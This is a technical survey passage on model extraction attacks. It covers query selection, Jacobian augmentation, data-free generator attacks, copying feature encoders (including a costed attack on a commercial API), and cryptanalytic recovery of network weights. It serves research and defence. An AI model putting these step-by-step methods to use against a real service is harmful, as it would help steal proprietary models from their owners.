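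*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) selects individual photographs instead of classes. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, its best strategy for images has two steps. The attacker first shortlists the photographs closest to the copy's decision boundaries, measured by how small an alteration would change the copy's prediction. The attacker then picks the shortlisted photographs that differ most from those already sent, to avoid querying near-duplicates. Both steps use only the copy, so they require no queries.

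*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) selects public images on which the copy is uncertain and which should reduce its mismatch with the victim. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, its copy of a CIFAR-10 victim reached 71.65% accuracy after 8,400 label-only queries, compared with the victim's 91.82%. ActiveThief's label-only copies had a fidelity of 64.23% after 10,000 queries, 78.36% after 30,000 and 84.99% after 120,000. An attacker with 5,000 in-domain images and a pretrained network does better than any of these, so careful selection only partly makes up for the lack of in-domain images.

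### Altering a few seed images

Some attackers have a few in-domain images but not enough to train a copy. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, proposed making more of them by a method called Jacobian-based augmentation. The attack runs in rounds that each double the transfer set, as described earlier, and the attacker makes each new image x′ from an existing image x:

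x′ = x + λ · sign(∂cₖ(x)/∂x), where k is the class the victim gave x

The derivative measures how the copy's probability for class k responds to each pixel. The attacker keeps only its sign, so every pixel goes up or down by the same small amount λ. The Jacobian in the name is the table of these derivatives, with a row for each class, and the formula uses the row for class k. The attacker can calculate the derivatives exactly because the copy is their own network.

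The new images lie in directions where the copy's output changes quickly, so the victim's predictions help to correct the copy's decision boundaries. This suits an attacker who wants adversarial examples, the method's original purpose, but it is a weak way to steal a model's accuracy. *D-ADD* reports that the resulting copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says the method succeeds only on small datasets. An altered photograph of a cat still shows the same cat in the same pose, so 100 seed images expanded to 6,400 still contain only 100 scenes.

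Oliynyk and colleagues tested a related method, which alters each image just enough to change the copy's prediction. Using generated images, they compared sending only new images with splitting the queries after the first round equally between altered and new ones. The split lowered accuracy in 10 of 15 settings, and the largest gain was about three points. The attack also didn't help much with reconnaissance, because at most 16% of the adversarial examples made on the copies also fooled the victim. The researchers suspect that the alterations were too slight.

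### Generating the queries

In a data-free attack, the attacker has no images at all and trains a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). Truong and colleagues set the generator and the copy against each other. Write Vₖ(x) and Cₖ(x) for the logits that the victim and the copy give to class k, and measure their disagreement on an image by

D(x) = Σₖ |Vₖ(x) − Cₖ(x)|

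The generator tries to produce images on which the disagreement is large, and the copy tries to make it small:

min over C, max over G, of E[D(G(z))]

where E is the average over random z. In each round, the attacker updates the generator once and the copy five times. Nothing in this objective rewards realistic pictures. The generator only has to find inputs that the copy still gets wrong, and those inputs change as the copy improves.

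The victim returns probabilities instead of logits, but the attacker can recover the logits almost exactly. As with softening, the attacker starts from the logarithms of the probabilities, which are the logits shifted by the same amount for every class. If the logits average zero, subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the shift:

Vₖ(x) ≈ log vₖ(x) − (1/K) Σⱼ log vⱼ(x)

where K is the number of classes. In the three architectures that Truong and colleagues checked, the logits did average almost exactly zero. When they skipped this correction, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 copy fell from 88.1% to 73.2%.

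*MAZE* (2020), developed at the same time, also trains a generator and a copy against each other, but measures disagreement between victim and copy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ vₖ log(vₖ/cₖ). As the copy gets closer to the victim, the gradients of this divergence shrink faster than those of D, so the generator has less to learn from. Switching to it lowered Truong and colleagues' result from 88.1% to 76.7%.

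### Estimating gradients from answers

The attacker can train the copy using only the victim's answers and the copy's own gradients. Training the generator is harder. To change an image so that the victim and the copy disagree more, the attacker would have to calculate how the victim's output depends on each pixel, which requires the victim's weights.

Both attacks estimate this from extra queries. The attacker picks a random direction u in pixel space, moves the image x a tiny distance ε along it, and queries the victim on the result. If the disagreement has grown, the attacker pushes the generator in that direction, and if it has shrunk, in the opposite one. With m random directions, the estimated gradient is

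(1/m) Σᵢ d · [D(x + εuᵢ) − D(x)] / ε · uᵢ

where d is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Estimating the gradient for the generator's weights directly would take far more queries, because there are millions of them. The attacker instead estimates how D depends on the image, then calculates exactly how the image depends on the generator's weights.

A gradient estimate made from a single direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, but it still points slightly uphill, which is enough for the attack to work. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction per estimate, and 20 million with ten. More directions give a better gradient but leave fewer queries for training the copy, whose share of the budget falls from 71% to 31%. When the researchers reversed the estimate at random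 half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

The full attack on CIFAR-10 used 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the victim's training set, and produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.5%. Another 10 million queries raised the copy's accuracy to 89.9%. On house numbers, 2 million queries produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy, compared with the victim's 96.2%. These totals exclude the queries spent on finding good settings, which Truong and colleagues acknowledge can affect the result. When they tried to reproduce MAZE from its paper, they reached at most 45.6% on CIFAR-10. The MAZE paper had reported 89.85% after 30 million queries, with a different victim.

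### Cutting the number of queries

At these budgets, even a small fee makes the attack uneconomical, so later work has tried to get more from each query. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes several of these methods. DFMS trains the generator to produce images spread evenly over the classes, DisGUIDE reuses earlier queries, and IDEAL sends only the generated images on which the copy is most confident.

DisGUIDE and Dual Student Networks also train two copies at once, and they train the generator to produce images on which the copies disagree. Because the attacker has both copies, they can calculate the generator's gradients exactly, without using queries to estimate them. This is especially useful against victims that return only labels, because a tiny change to an image rarely changes the label, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. QUDA (2023) is designed for much smaller query budgets.

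Oliynyk and colleagues generated their images with Stable Diffusion, a public network that produces images from text. They prompted it with the name of each CIFAR-10 class, added variations such as "cassowary photo" and "ostrich photo" to make the birds more diverse, and listed faults to avoid, such as extra limbs. They then chose among the images using a faster version of ActiveThief's method. The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10.

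| Attack | Answers | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truong and colleagues | vectors | 20 million | 95.50% | 88.10% |
| MAZE | vectors | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| DFMS | vectors | 8 million | 95.50% | 91.24% |
| DisGUIDE | vectors | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.02% |
| QUDA | vectors | 100,000 | 81.74% | 70.30% |
| DFMS | labels | 8 million | 95.50% | 84.51% |
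| DisGUIDE | labels | 8 million | 95.54% | 87.93% |
| Dual Student Networks | labels | 20 million | 95.50% | 78.72% |
| Stable Diffusion pictures | labels | 10,000 | 93.61% | 78.51% |

Oliynyk and colleagues put the reduction in queries at two orders of magnitude, and compared with Dual Student Networks it is a factor of 2,000. DFMS and DisGUIDE still make better copies from labels, but they need 8 million queries.

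The saving comes largely from using pretrained models. Stable Diffusion had already learned to draw frogs and trucks from a huge collection of real photographs, and the copy started from ImageNet weights. When Oliynyk and colleagues sent the victim 10,000 randomly chosen generated pictures, the pretrained copy reached 73.72%, while a smaller network trained from scratch reached 43.02%. The attacker also has to know the names of the victim's classes, which Knockoff Nets and the earlier data-free attacks did not require.

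Here too, the victim may do little more than label pictures, and an attacker who asks an image generator for a picture of a frog already has a label for it. The victim's answer matched the requested class on 91.4% of the generated pictures, so a classifier trained with the requested classes as labels might do nearly as well as one trained on the victim's answers.

Generated pictures are also too easy a test of the copy. The copy trained on 10,000 random generated pictures agreed with the victim on 92.38% of the generated pictures held back from training, but on only 73.40% of real CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker with no real images to test on would think the copy much better than it was. With the same victim and query budget, real photographs from CINIC-10 gave a copy with 84.83% accuracy, 11 points higher than the copy trained on generated pictures. Better image generators may narrow that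 gap, since Oliynyk and colleagues used an older version of Stable Diffusion and say that they made no great effort to improve the pictures.

### Why out-of-domain answers help at all

Shafran and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a classifier's answers about house numbers can reveal how it tells cats from dogs. The model has two input values, x and y, and separates two classes by the line y = αx. Suppose that customers send only inputs with x between 20 and 80. The line continues outside that range, so an attacker who finds it at x = 10 also knows where it runs at x = 50. The attacker only has to learn α, and the researchers calculate that two well-chosen points are enough, whether or not they are in-domain.

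Suppose the owner changes the model so that a different line separates the classes below 20, and another above 80. Each new line has its own slope and intercept, so the attacker has five numbers to learn and needs at least six points. With two new lines on each side, the attacker has nine numbers to learn and needs at least ten points. The model works exactly as before for customers, but an attacker who doesn't know where the in-domain range begins and ends has to learn all the lines, including the useless ones.

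An ordinary image classifier is more like the first model. It processes every input with the same weights, and its training gives it no separate rules for images outside its intended domain. Its outputs on unrelated photographs therefore depend on many of the features it uses to recognise cats.

To test how much attacks rely on this, Shafran and colleagues altered a CIFAR-10 victim so that it gave useless answers to out-of-domain queries. If the victim's top probability, after softening with a temperature of 2, is above a threshold, it answers normally. Otherwise it finds which of 50 reference points, five for each class, the image most resembles, and returns a made-up answer typical of a different class. Images near the same reference point get the same false class, so the false answers form regions with clear boundaries, and an attacker can't dismiss them as noise.

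The alteration removed most of the benefit of out-of-domain queries, even for Truong and colleagues' generator with its 20 million queries. Attackers with few in-domain images lost the most, and some ended up with a worse copy than if they had sent only those images. The copies agreed with the false answers more often than chance would explain, so they had used some of their capacity to learn boundaries that don't matter.

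The altered victim also gave false answers to many honest queries, because confidence is a crude test of whether an image is in-domain. Its accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 91.4% at a confidence threshold of 75%, to 84.1% at 90% and to 60.4% at 95%. At 99%, it gave false answers for almost every genuine test image, so a failed attack at that setting is not evidence about out-of-domain queries in particular. Shafran and colleagues present the altered victim as an experiment, not a defence.

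They also estimated how often a random input would be in-domain. For their CIFAR-10 model, they put the probability at 0.00001%, or one in ten million, which is the share of random inputs on which the victim was more than 90% confident, again at a temperature of 2. At the normal temperature of 1, the share was 59%, so the victim is often confident about random noise, and the estimate depends heavily on how they measured confidence. Neither figure measures how often random pixels form a recognisable picture, which must be far rarer than one in ten million. Even at one in ten million, an attacker who sent 20 million random images would expect only about two in-domain ones.

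## How copying scales to larger networks and feature encoders

Commercial image models usually take larger images, sort them into more classes and have more layers than the CIFAR-10 classifiers used in most extraction experiments. Most owners also adapt a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch, which can make the model easier to copy.

Larger images make little difference to an attacker who has real photographs. Atli and colleagues copied five pretrained victim models, two of which worked on 32-pixel images enlarged to 224 pixels. Those two were hardly easier to copy than the models for birds and everyday objects, which used images that were originally larger.

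Large images are a greater problem for attackers who generate their queries. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. The average alignment between a random direction and the true gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values, so each gradient estimate would be about seven times less accurate. Oliynyk and colleagues consider it an open question whether data-free attacks would work at high resolution.

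The number of classes matters mainly when the victim returns only labels. Atli and colleagues copied a 256-class victim as successfully as a 43-class one when they had full probability vectors. In a separate run, withholding the probabilities reduced the accuracy of a copy that recognised 200 bird species from 54.8% to 18.0%.

### Copies simpler or more complex than the victim

An attacker rarely knows how many layers the victim network has. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested how much a wrong guess weakens the attack. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers with one to five layers and attacked each with copies of one to five layers, using seven rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation and repeating every pairing ten times. All the networks started from random weights.

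Copies with at least as many layers as the victim nearly always matched its predictions well. Simpler copies did worse, and some agreed with the victim less often after the attacker added synthetic queries than before. A network that is too simple can't represent the victim's decision boundaries, however many answers the attacker collects.

Adversarial examples, by contrast, usually transferred better when the copy had the same design as the victim. Those made on a three-layer copy fooled the three-layer victim 78.4% of the time. The rate was 85% lower with a one-layer copy and 53% lower with a five-layer copy. Transfer was worse in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairings, although in two of them the difference was under 1%. A thief who doesn't know the victim's design should therefore choose a large network, while an attacker preparing adversarial examples has more reason to find out the design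 first. These networks were tiny by modern standards, with at most 1.1 million weights, and none was pre-trained.

### When both sides start from a public network

Atli and colleagues ran the same attack on their pretrained victims and on smaller victims trained from scratch. They based the copies on two pretrained networks, ResNet-34 and VGG16. The figures in brackets are the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's.

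| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG16 copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97) | 90.1% (0.92) |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.59) | 56.2% (0.61) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93) | 82.9% (0.87) |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73) | 64.7% (0.76) |

The smaller victims were much harder to copy. A likely explanation is that they had learned features only from traffic signs or CIFAR-10 images, whereas the pretrained victims and the copies had all learned their basic visual features from ImageNet, which also supplied the attacker's queries. The smaller victims' outputs on unrelated photographs would be harder for an ImageNet network to reproduce. A mismatch in architecture can't be the main reason, because VGG16 copied ResNet-34 fairly well even though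 the two are also quite different. But the victims also differed in depth, accuracy and training method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

A simple case shows why a huge victim need not be hard to copy. Suppose the owner downloads a public network, leaves its weights alone and trains only a new final layer, which engineers call linear probing. Write φ(x) for the features that the public network calculates from image x. The victim is then

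v(x) = softmax(Wφ(x) + b)

and an attacker who downloads the same network already has φ. For any two classes j and k, with wⱼ and wₖ the corresponding rows of W,

ln(vⱼ(x) / vₖ(x)) = (wⱼ − wₖ)·φ(x) + bⱼ − bₖ

This is the same kind of linear equation that Tramèr and colleagues solved to copy logistic regressions, with features in place of raw inputs. If φ(x) has 1,024 numbers, then 1,025 suitable images are enough to determine the victim's predictions, however many weights the public network has. The attacker needs precise probabilities and has to guess which network the owner used. If the owner also retrains the earlier layers, φ changes and the method is only approximate.

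Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested a similar case in which the victim returned only labels. Their largest victim was ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches 16 pixels wide and relates them to one another. It has 303 million weights, of which the owner trained only the final layer. The attacker, limited to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, also trained a new final layer on a public ViT-L/16. On CIFAR-10, the copy's fidelity was 94.28%, compared with 73.20% for the same attack on a ResNet-18 victim with 11 million weights.

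Raj and Varma conclude that owners who build on large public networks may gain accuracy but lose protection against copying. Their results fit the argument about shared features better than a general rule that large networks are easier to copy. The 94.28% comes from the one pairing in which victim and copy had the same architecture and probably identical features. The ResNet-18 victim was also only 80.74% accurate, which limits fidelity because a copy seldom reproduces a victim's mistakes. On Caltech, the dataset of everyday objects, the copy of a ResNet-101 had higher fidelity (56.75%) than copies of the small and medium vision transformers (54.22% and 54.72%).

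The advantage also weakened when the owner retrained every layer. On CIFAR-10, the copy of a fully retrained ResNet-34 had 94.74% accuracy, while the copy of a medium vision transformer had 91.48%, even though the transformer victim was more accurate. The victim's size seems to matter less than how closely its features match those of a model the attacker can download.

A strong public network also helps an attacker copy ordinary victims. Raj and Varma attacked the ResNet-18 victim with a copy based on CLIP, a public model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Its fidelity was 77.12%, compared with 64.53% for a copy based on ResNet-34. But a public network can't replace an owner's private data. The classifier trained on a billion Instagram images still had half the error of its copy.

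### Copying an encoder

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that describe the image. Some companies sell these vectors. Customers send their own labelled images, get the vectors back, and train a small classifier on them. One encoder can serve many classifiers, so an attacker who copies it gets a starting point for tasks its owner never considered.

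Owners often train encoders without labels, using contrastive learning. This trains the network to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same picture, such as a mirrored one and a greyscale one, and dissimilar vectors for different pictures.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, copied encoders by training a new network to produce the same vectors. Let V(x) and C(x) now stand for the feature vectors of the victim and the copy, and A(x) for a randomly altered version of image x. The attacker adjusts the copy to reduce

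(1/N) · Σᵢ [ ‖V(xᵢ) − C(xᵢ)‖ + λ‖V(xᵢ) − C(A(xᵢ))‖ ]

where N is the number of images, ‖…‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors, and λ, set to 20, is the weight of the second term. The first term makes the copy match the victim on the original images. The second makes the copy give each altered image the vector that the victim gave the original. This saves queries, because contrastive learning has already taught the victim to give both versions nearly the same vector.

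Liu and colleagues attacked an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and used the copy to build a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier reached 79.17% accuracy with 2,500 queries to the victim. Querying the victim on every altered image took 252,500 queries and gave about the same accuracy, 79.11%. Without altered images, accuracy was 51.50%. Using the cross-entropy loss that attackers use on classifiers gave only 9.54%, because a feature vector isn't a set of probabilities.

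An encoder trained on the attacker's 2,500 images by ordinary contrastive learning, without querying the victim, reached 71.40%, so the victim's outputs added about eight points.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, used the victim's vectors for other images as well. Write s(a, b) for the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each image i in a batch, the loss is

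−log [ exp(s(Cᵢ, Vᵢ)/τ) / (Σₖ exp(s(Cᵢ, Vₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(s(Cᵢ, Cₖ)/τ)) ]

where Cᵢ and Vᵢ are the copy's and the victim's vectors for two altered versions of image i, and τ is a temperature. Reducing this loss pulls the copy's vector towards the victim's vector for the same image and pushes it away from both models' vectors for other images. The other images act as reference points, which help most when the attacker's pictures are unlike the victim's. For one victim trained on CIFAR-10, the new loss raised fidelity from 47.9% to 84.1% when the attacker used pictures from another collection.

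### Why a feature vector reveals more than a label

A label for one of 1,000 classes carries at most about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022), Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues attacked an ImageNet encoder that returns 2,048 numbers per image. These numbers are partly redundant, but each answer still constrains the copy in many more ways than a label does. The vector also preserves details that a classifier discards, so two photographs of dogs with the same label may have vectors that differ according to pose, colour and background.

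Dziedzic and colleagues compared copying an encoder from its vectors with copying a CIFAR-10 classifier, built on the same encoder, from its labels. They tested both copies as starting points for new classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the copy made from vectors reached 75.5% and the one made from labels reached 66.9%. On house numbers, which the CIFAR-10 labels don't cover, the scores were 69.6% and 38.1%.

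The advantage of vectors over labels is largest for attackers with unsuitable images. Sha and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 victim with images from CIFAR-10 and reached a fidelity of 78.5% using vectors and 71.2% using labels. When they queried it with photographs of house numbers, fidelity was 50.7% using vectors and only 19.2% using labels. An encoder's owner can't prevent this by returning labels instead, because customers pay for the vectors.

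### The cost and quality of copied encoders

Copying an encoder takes much less computation than training one. Liu and colleagues copied CLIP's image encoder with 113,000 queries and 53.9 hours on one graphics processor. OpenAI trained the original on 592 processors for 432 hours each, or 255,744 processor-hours. That is nearly 5,000 times as many, though the comparison is approximate because the processors were of different types. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on CLIP. CLIP is public, but an attacker might be able to copy a private encoder of that size in the same way.

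They also attacked a commercial encoder from Clarifai, which charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries. Copying the encoder took 5,000 queries and cost $16 in fees. Training and testing four classifiers by querying Clarifai's encoder directly cost $931.60. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 95% as accurate as those built on the original.

Copying a small encoder saves much less. Sha and colleagues estimate that training a CIFAR-10 encoder from scratch takes 20 hours and costs $58.68, while copying it takes 37 minutes and costs $11.83, of which $10 is for queries.

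The high accuracy ratios are partly due to easy tests. Liu and colleagues tested their copies on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Dziedzic and colleagues included harder tasks when they copied an encoder trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on their copies. The attacker's queries came from the encoder's training set.

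| Queries | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 88.5% | 65.2% | 35.1% |
| 100,000 | 89.0% | 68.1% | 38.9% |
| 200,000 | 90.5% | 79.0% | 53.4% |
| 250,000 | 90.2% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Victim itself | 91.9% | 90.3% | 71.5% |

After 50,000 queries, the copy almost matched the victim on clothing images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was still more than 14 points behind after 250,000 queries. An attacker needs many more queries to copy everything the victim can do than to copy an encoder for one simple task.

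### Vision-language models

There is little published evidence on how well an attacker can copy a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists attacks on object detectors, image-to-image models, and text-to-image models, but these models perform different tasks.

*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes an attack that recovers part of a vision-language model's design but doesn't produce a copy of the model. Many of these models cut images into square patches, as ViT-L/16 does. An image of 224 by 224 pixels makes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 patches of 14 by 14. Before that step, the model resizes, crops and rescales the image, which also affects its answers. The attacker infers the patch size and these preprocessing settings from the answers, then uses them to design altered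 images that work better against that family of models.

To copy the whole model, an attacker would probably train an open vision-language model on the victim's written answers. If both models use a public encoder such as CLIP, their shared pre-training could make the visual part easier to copy. The language part may be harder. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an early attempt to imitate ChatGPT, in which open models picked up its style but remained much less reliable on facts. That result is old for language models and didn't involve images.

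### Why published results are hard to compare

A reader who saw only the success rate for the pretrained CIFAR-10 victim in Atli and colleagues' table, and didn't know that it was pretrained, might wrongly expect the attack to work as well on any other victim model.

Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, only seven report whether the victim was pretrained, and 18 report whether the copy was. At most 11 of the papers share the same assumptions about the attacker. None attacks a vision transformer, and only eight use CIFAR-100, while 45 use CIFAR-10 or small greyscale images of digits or clothing. Success on these easy datasets may not carry over to harder ones. For example, one attack that queries the victim with random noise works on digits but fails on CIFAR-10.

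Papers also measure success differently. No measure appears in all 47, and many leave out fidelity. Accuracy is the most common, but it means little without the victim's accuracy, and even the ratio of the two can mislead. Liu and colleagues' copy of a CIFAR-10 encoder reached 129% of its victim's accuracy on house numbers. They suspect the attacker's ImageNet pictures suited that task better than the victim's training images did. The copy was also a larger network, which may have helped.

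Query counts have similar problems. Some papers report the number of queries an attack needs before the copy stops improving, and others report a limit the researchers chose in advance. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest relating the count to the size of the victim's training set or to its number of weights. The second measure would make attacks on pretrained victims look more efficient than they are. Raj and Varma used one query for every 60,000 weights in ViT-L/16, but the attacker had downloaded nearly all of those weights and had to learn only the final layer, which has about 10,000 weights.

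Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report accuracy and fidelity together, state where both networks' starting weights came from, and test each part of a new attack separately. The encoder experiments show the value of also comparing the copy with a model the attacker could have built from the same images without querying the victim.

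## Recovering the exact weights of deep networks

Even a well-trained copy only approximates the victim model. Some attackers instead calculate the victim's weights from its outputs. Their queries look nothing like the in-domain photographs used to train a copy, and so far the method works only on networks much smaller than those in commercial use.

### Solving equations for a logistic regression

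Each probability that a logistic regression returns gives the attacker one linear equation. With two features, there are three unknowns to find:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β

Suppose the victim gives these answers:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability p | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first query gives β = −1. The second gives w₁ + β = 1, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ + β = −0.5, so w₂ = 0.5. The attacker now has the whole model.

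The same method works with more features, and random inputs are almost always sufficient. Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression trained on census data at Amazon with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for responses. Decision trees have no weights to solve for, so they need a different attack.

### Why training a copy doesn't recover the weights

A deep network doesn't give linear equations, because each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it. The attacker can still look for weights that fit the victim's outputs, which in practice means training a copy, but many sets of weights fit the same transfer set. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a copy can agree with a classifier on a test set without having the same weights.

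An attacker who has only a fixed list of inputs and answers also faces a theoretical obstacle. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) cite a 1993 proof that even deciding whether some network with two layers and three neurons fits such a list is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An attacker who chooses the inputs probably doesn't face this obstacle.

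No query can reveal some details of the weights. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves every answer the same, as does doubling all the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it. Recovery therefore counts as exact even if the recovered weights differ from the originals in these ways.

### Finding a neuron by its kink

Each neuron in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the total. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. When the input changes only slightly, usually no neuron switches, and the network behaves like a linear function, f(x) = Γx + γ. Further away, some neuron switches and Γ changes. A graph of the output along any straight line through the input space therefore consists of straight segments that meet at kinks, and each kink is a point where a neuron's total is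 exactly zero.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these kinks to recover the weights. They compared the problem to breaking a cipher by encrypting chosen messages, and this type of attack on networks is now called cryptanalytic extraction.

Suppose the victim is this network, with two inputs and a single neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

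The attacker knows the design but not the numbers. Keeping x₂ at 0, they query the victim at x₁ = 0 and 0.1 and get 0 both times, so the slope there is 0. At x₁ = 1 and 1.1 they get 3 and 3.6, a slope of 6. There must be a kink in between, and if there is only one, it lies where the two straight lines meet:

3 + 6(x₁ − 1) = 0, so x₁ = 0.5

A query at that point returns 0, the value predicted from both lines. In a larger network, the result often won't match the prediction because the interval contains several kinks. The attacker then halves the interval and tries again.

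Next the attacker measures the gradient, the list of slopes in each input direction, by changing each input slightly on both sides of the kink. The gradient is (0, 0) on one side and (6, −3) on the other. The difference, (6, −3), equals the neuron's outgoing weight of 3 multiplied by its incoming weights of 2 and −1. The attacker can't separate the 3 from the 2, but the ratio −3/6 = −1/2 is the ratio of the incoming weights, so they can set those weights to 1 and −0.5. The neuron's total is zero at (0.5, 0), so the bias must be −0.5. The result, 6 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5), is the same function as the victim network computes.

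This also works when the network has other neurons. They don't switch at this kink, so each contributes the same amount to the gradient on both sides, and the subtraction cancels their contributions.

But other neurons do hide the direction in which this neuron switches on. In the toy network, the side with zero gradient is obviously the off side. With other neurons present, neither gradient is zero. For any total z,

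ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

so a neuron and its mirror image, with every weight and the bias reversed, differ only by a straight line. They have the same kink. What the attacker gets from a kink is the neuron's signature, meaning its weights and bias up to an unknown multiple that may be negative. Working out whether the multiple is positive or negative is called sign recovery.

Signs are usually easy to recover in the first layer. If the layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, the attacker can calculate a change to the input that should raise one neuron's total without affecting the others. If the attacker has the sign right, making this change at the neuron's kink switches the neuron on and changes the output; otherwise the output stays the same.

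### Why deeper layers are harder

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any query and attack the remaining layers as a smaller network. In principle, they can repeat this until they reach the last layer.

But the attacker can't directly choose the second layer's inputs, which are the first layer's outputs. These are never negative, and on average about half are zero. A weight that multiplies zero has no effect on the answer, so a single kink reveals only part of a neuron's signature. The attacker has to find several kinks from the same neuron and combine the parts.

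Kinks from every layer are also mixed together. Carlini and colleagues sort them by treating each kink as if it came from the layer they are attacking. Two kinks from the same neuron in that layer then give matching signatures, while kinks from deeper layers give random-looking results that almost never match.

Measurement errors grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which can make the third layer unrecoverable. To limit this, Carlini and colleagues use their first estimate of a neuron's weights to predict where else it should have kinks, find the true kinks nearby, and solve for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵.

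Recovering the signs takes the most computation. The easy method needs nearly full control over a layer's inputs, which the attacker rarely has beyond the first few layers. Carlini and colleagues instead tried every combination of signs in a layer. The number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, from 1,024 for a layer of 10 neurons to about 10⁷⁷ for a layer of 256.

### Attacks that use numerical outputs

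Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network's architecture, can send any numbers as input and sees the output calculated to 64-bit precision, or about 16 digits. The largest network they recovered classified handwritten digits and had one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) of 128 neurons. Finding its 100,480 weights and biases took less than an hour and about 3 million queries, or about 30 for each weight or bias. The recovered network's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. The deepest network they attacked had three hidden layers but only 1,110 weights and biases.

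Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover the signs without guessing. At a neuron's kink, they make a small change to the input, a "wiggle", that strongly affects this neuron and hardly affects the others. The change passes through the neuron only in the direction where the neuron is on, so that direction usually moves the output more. They try the wiggle in two opposite directions, note which has the larger effect, and decide the neuron's sign by a vote over 200 kinks. With other methods for the first and last hidden layers, they found all 2,048 signs in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

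In their experiment on that network, Canales-Martínez and colleagues started from signatures that they assumed an attacker had already found, so they did not recover all of its roughly 1.2 million weights. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Deep* that no attack at the time could reliably find signatures beyond the third hidden layer. In deeper layers, the equations often contained too little independent information, so solving them gave wrong signatures. Attackers also mistook kinks from even deeper layers for kinks in the layer they were attacking.

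Liu and colleagues found ways to add independent equations and filter out the stray kinks. They recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each, without assuming that any part was already known. The CIFAR-10 version has about 25,000 weights and biases, but all except about 500 are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. On 73% of the input space, the recovered networks' outputs were within 0.04% of the victims'.

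### Attacks that use only labels

An attacker who sees only labels can still find bends in the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, repeatedly halves the distance between them to find the boundary, and then follows it until its direction changes. The attacker can learn which way each flat piece faces, but not how steeply the scores change across it, so one bend only narrows the direction of the neuron's weights to a plane. A second bend from the same neuron usually determines the direction.

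The first attack of this kind, in 2024, took exponential time and worked only on tiny networks. In 2025, a team that included Carlini described a polynomial-time method, whose running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each added neuron. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons and nearly a million weights. But this experiment was also not a complete attack from the outside, because some steps used gradients and neuron states read from inside the victim network.

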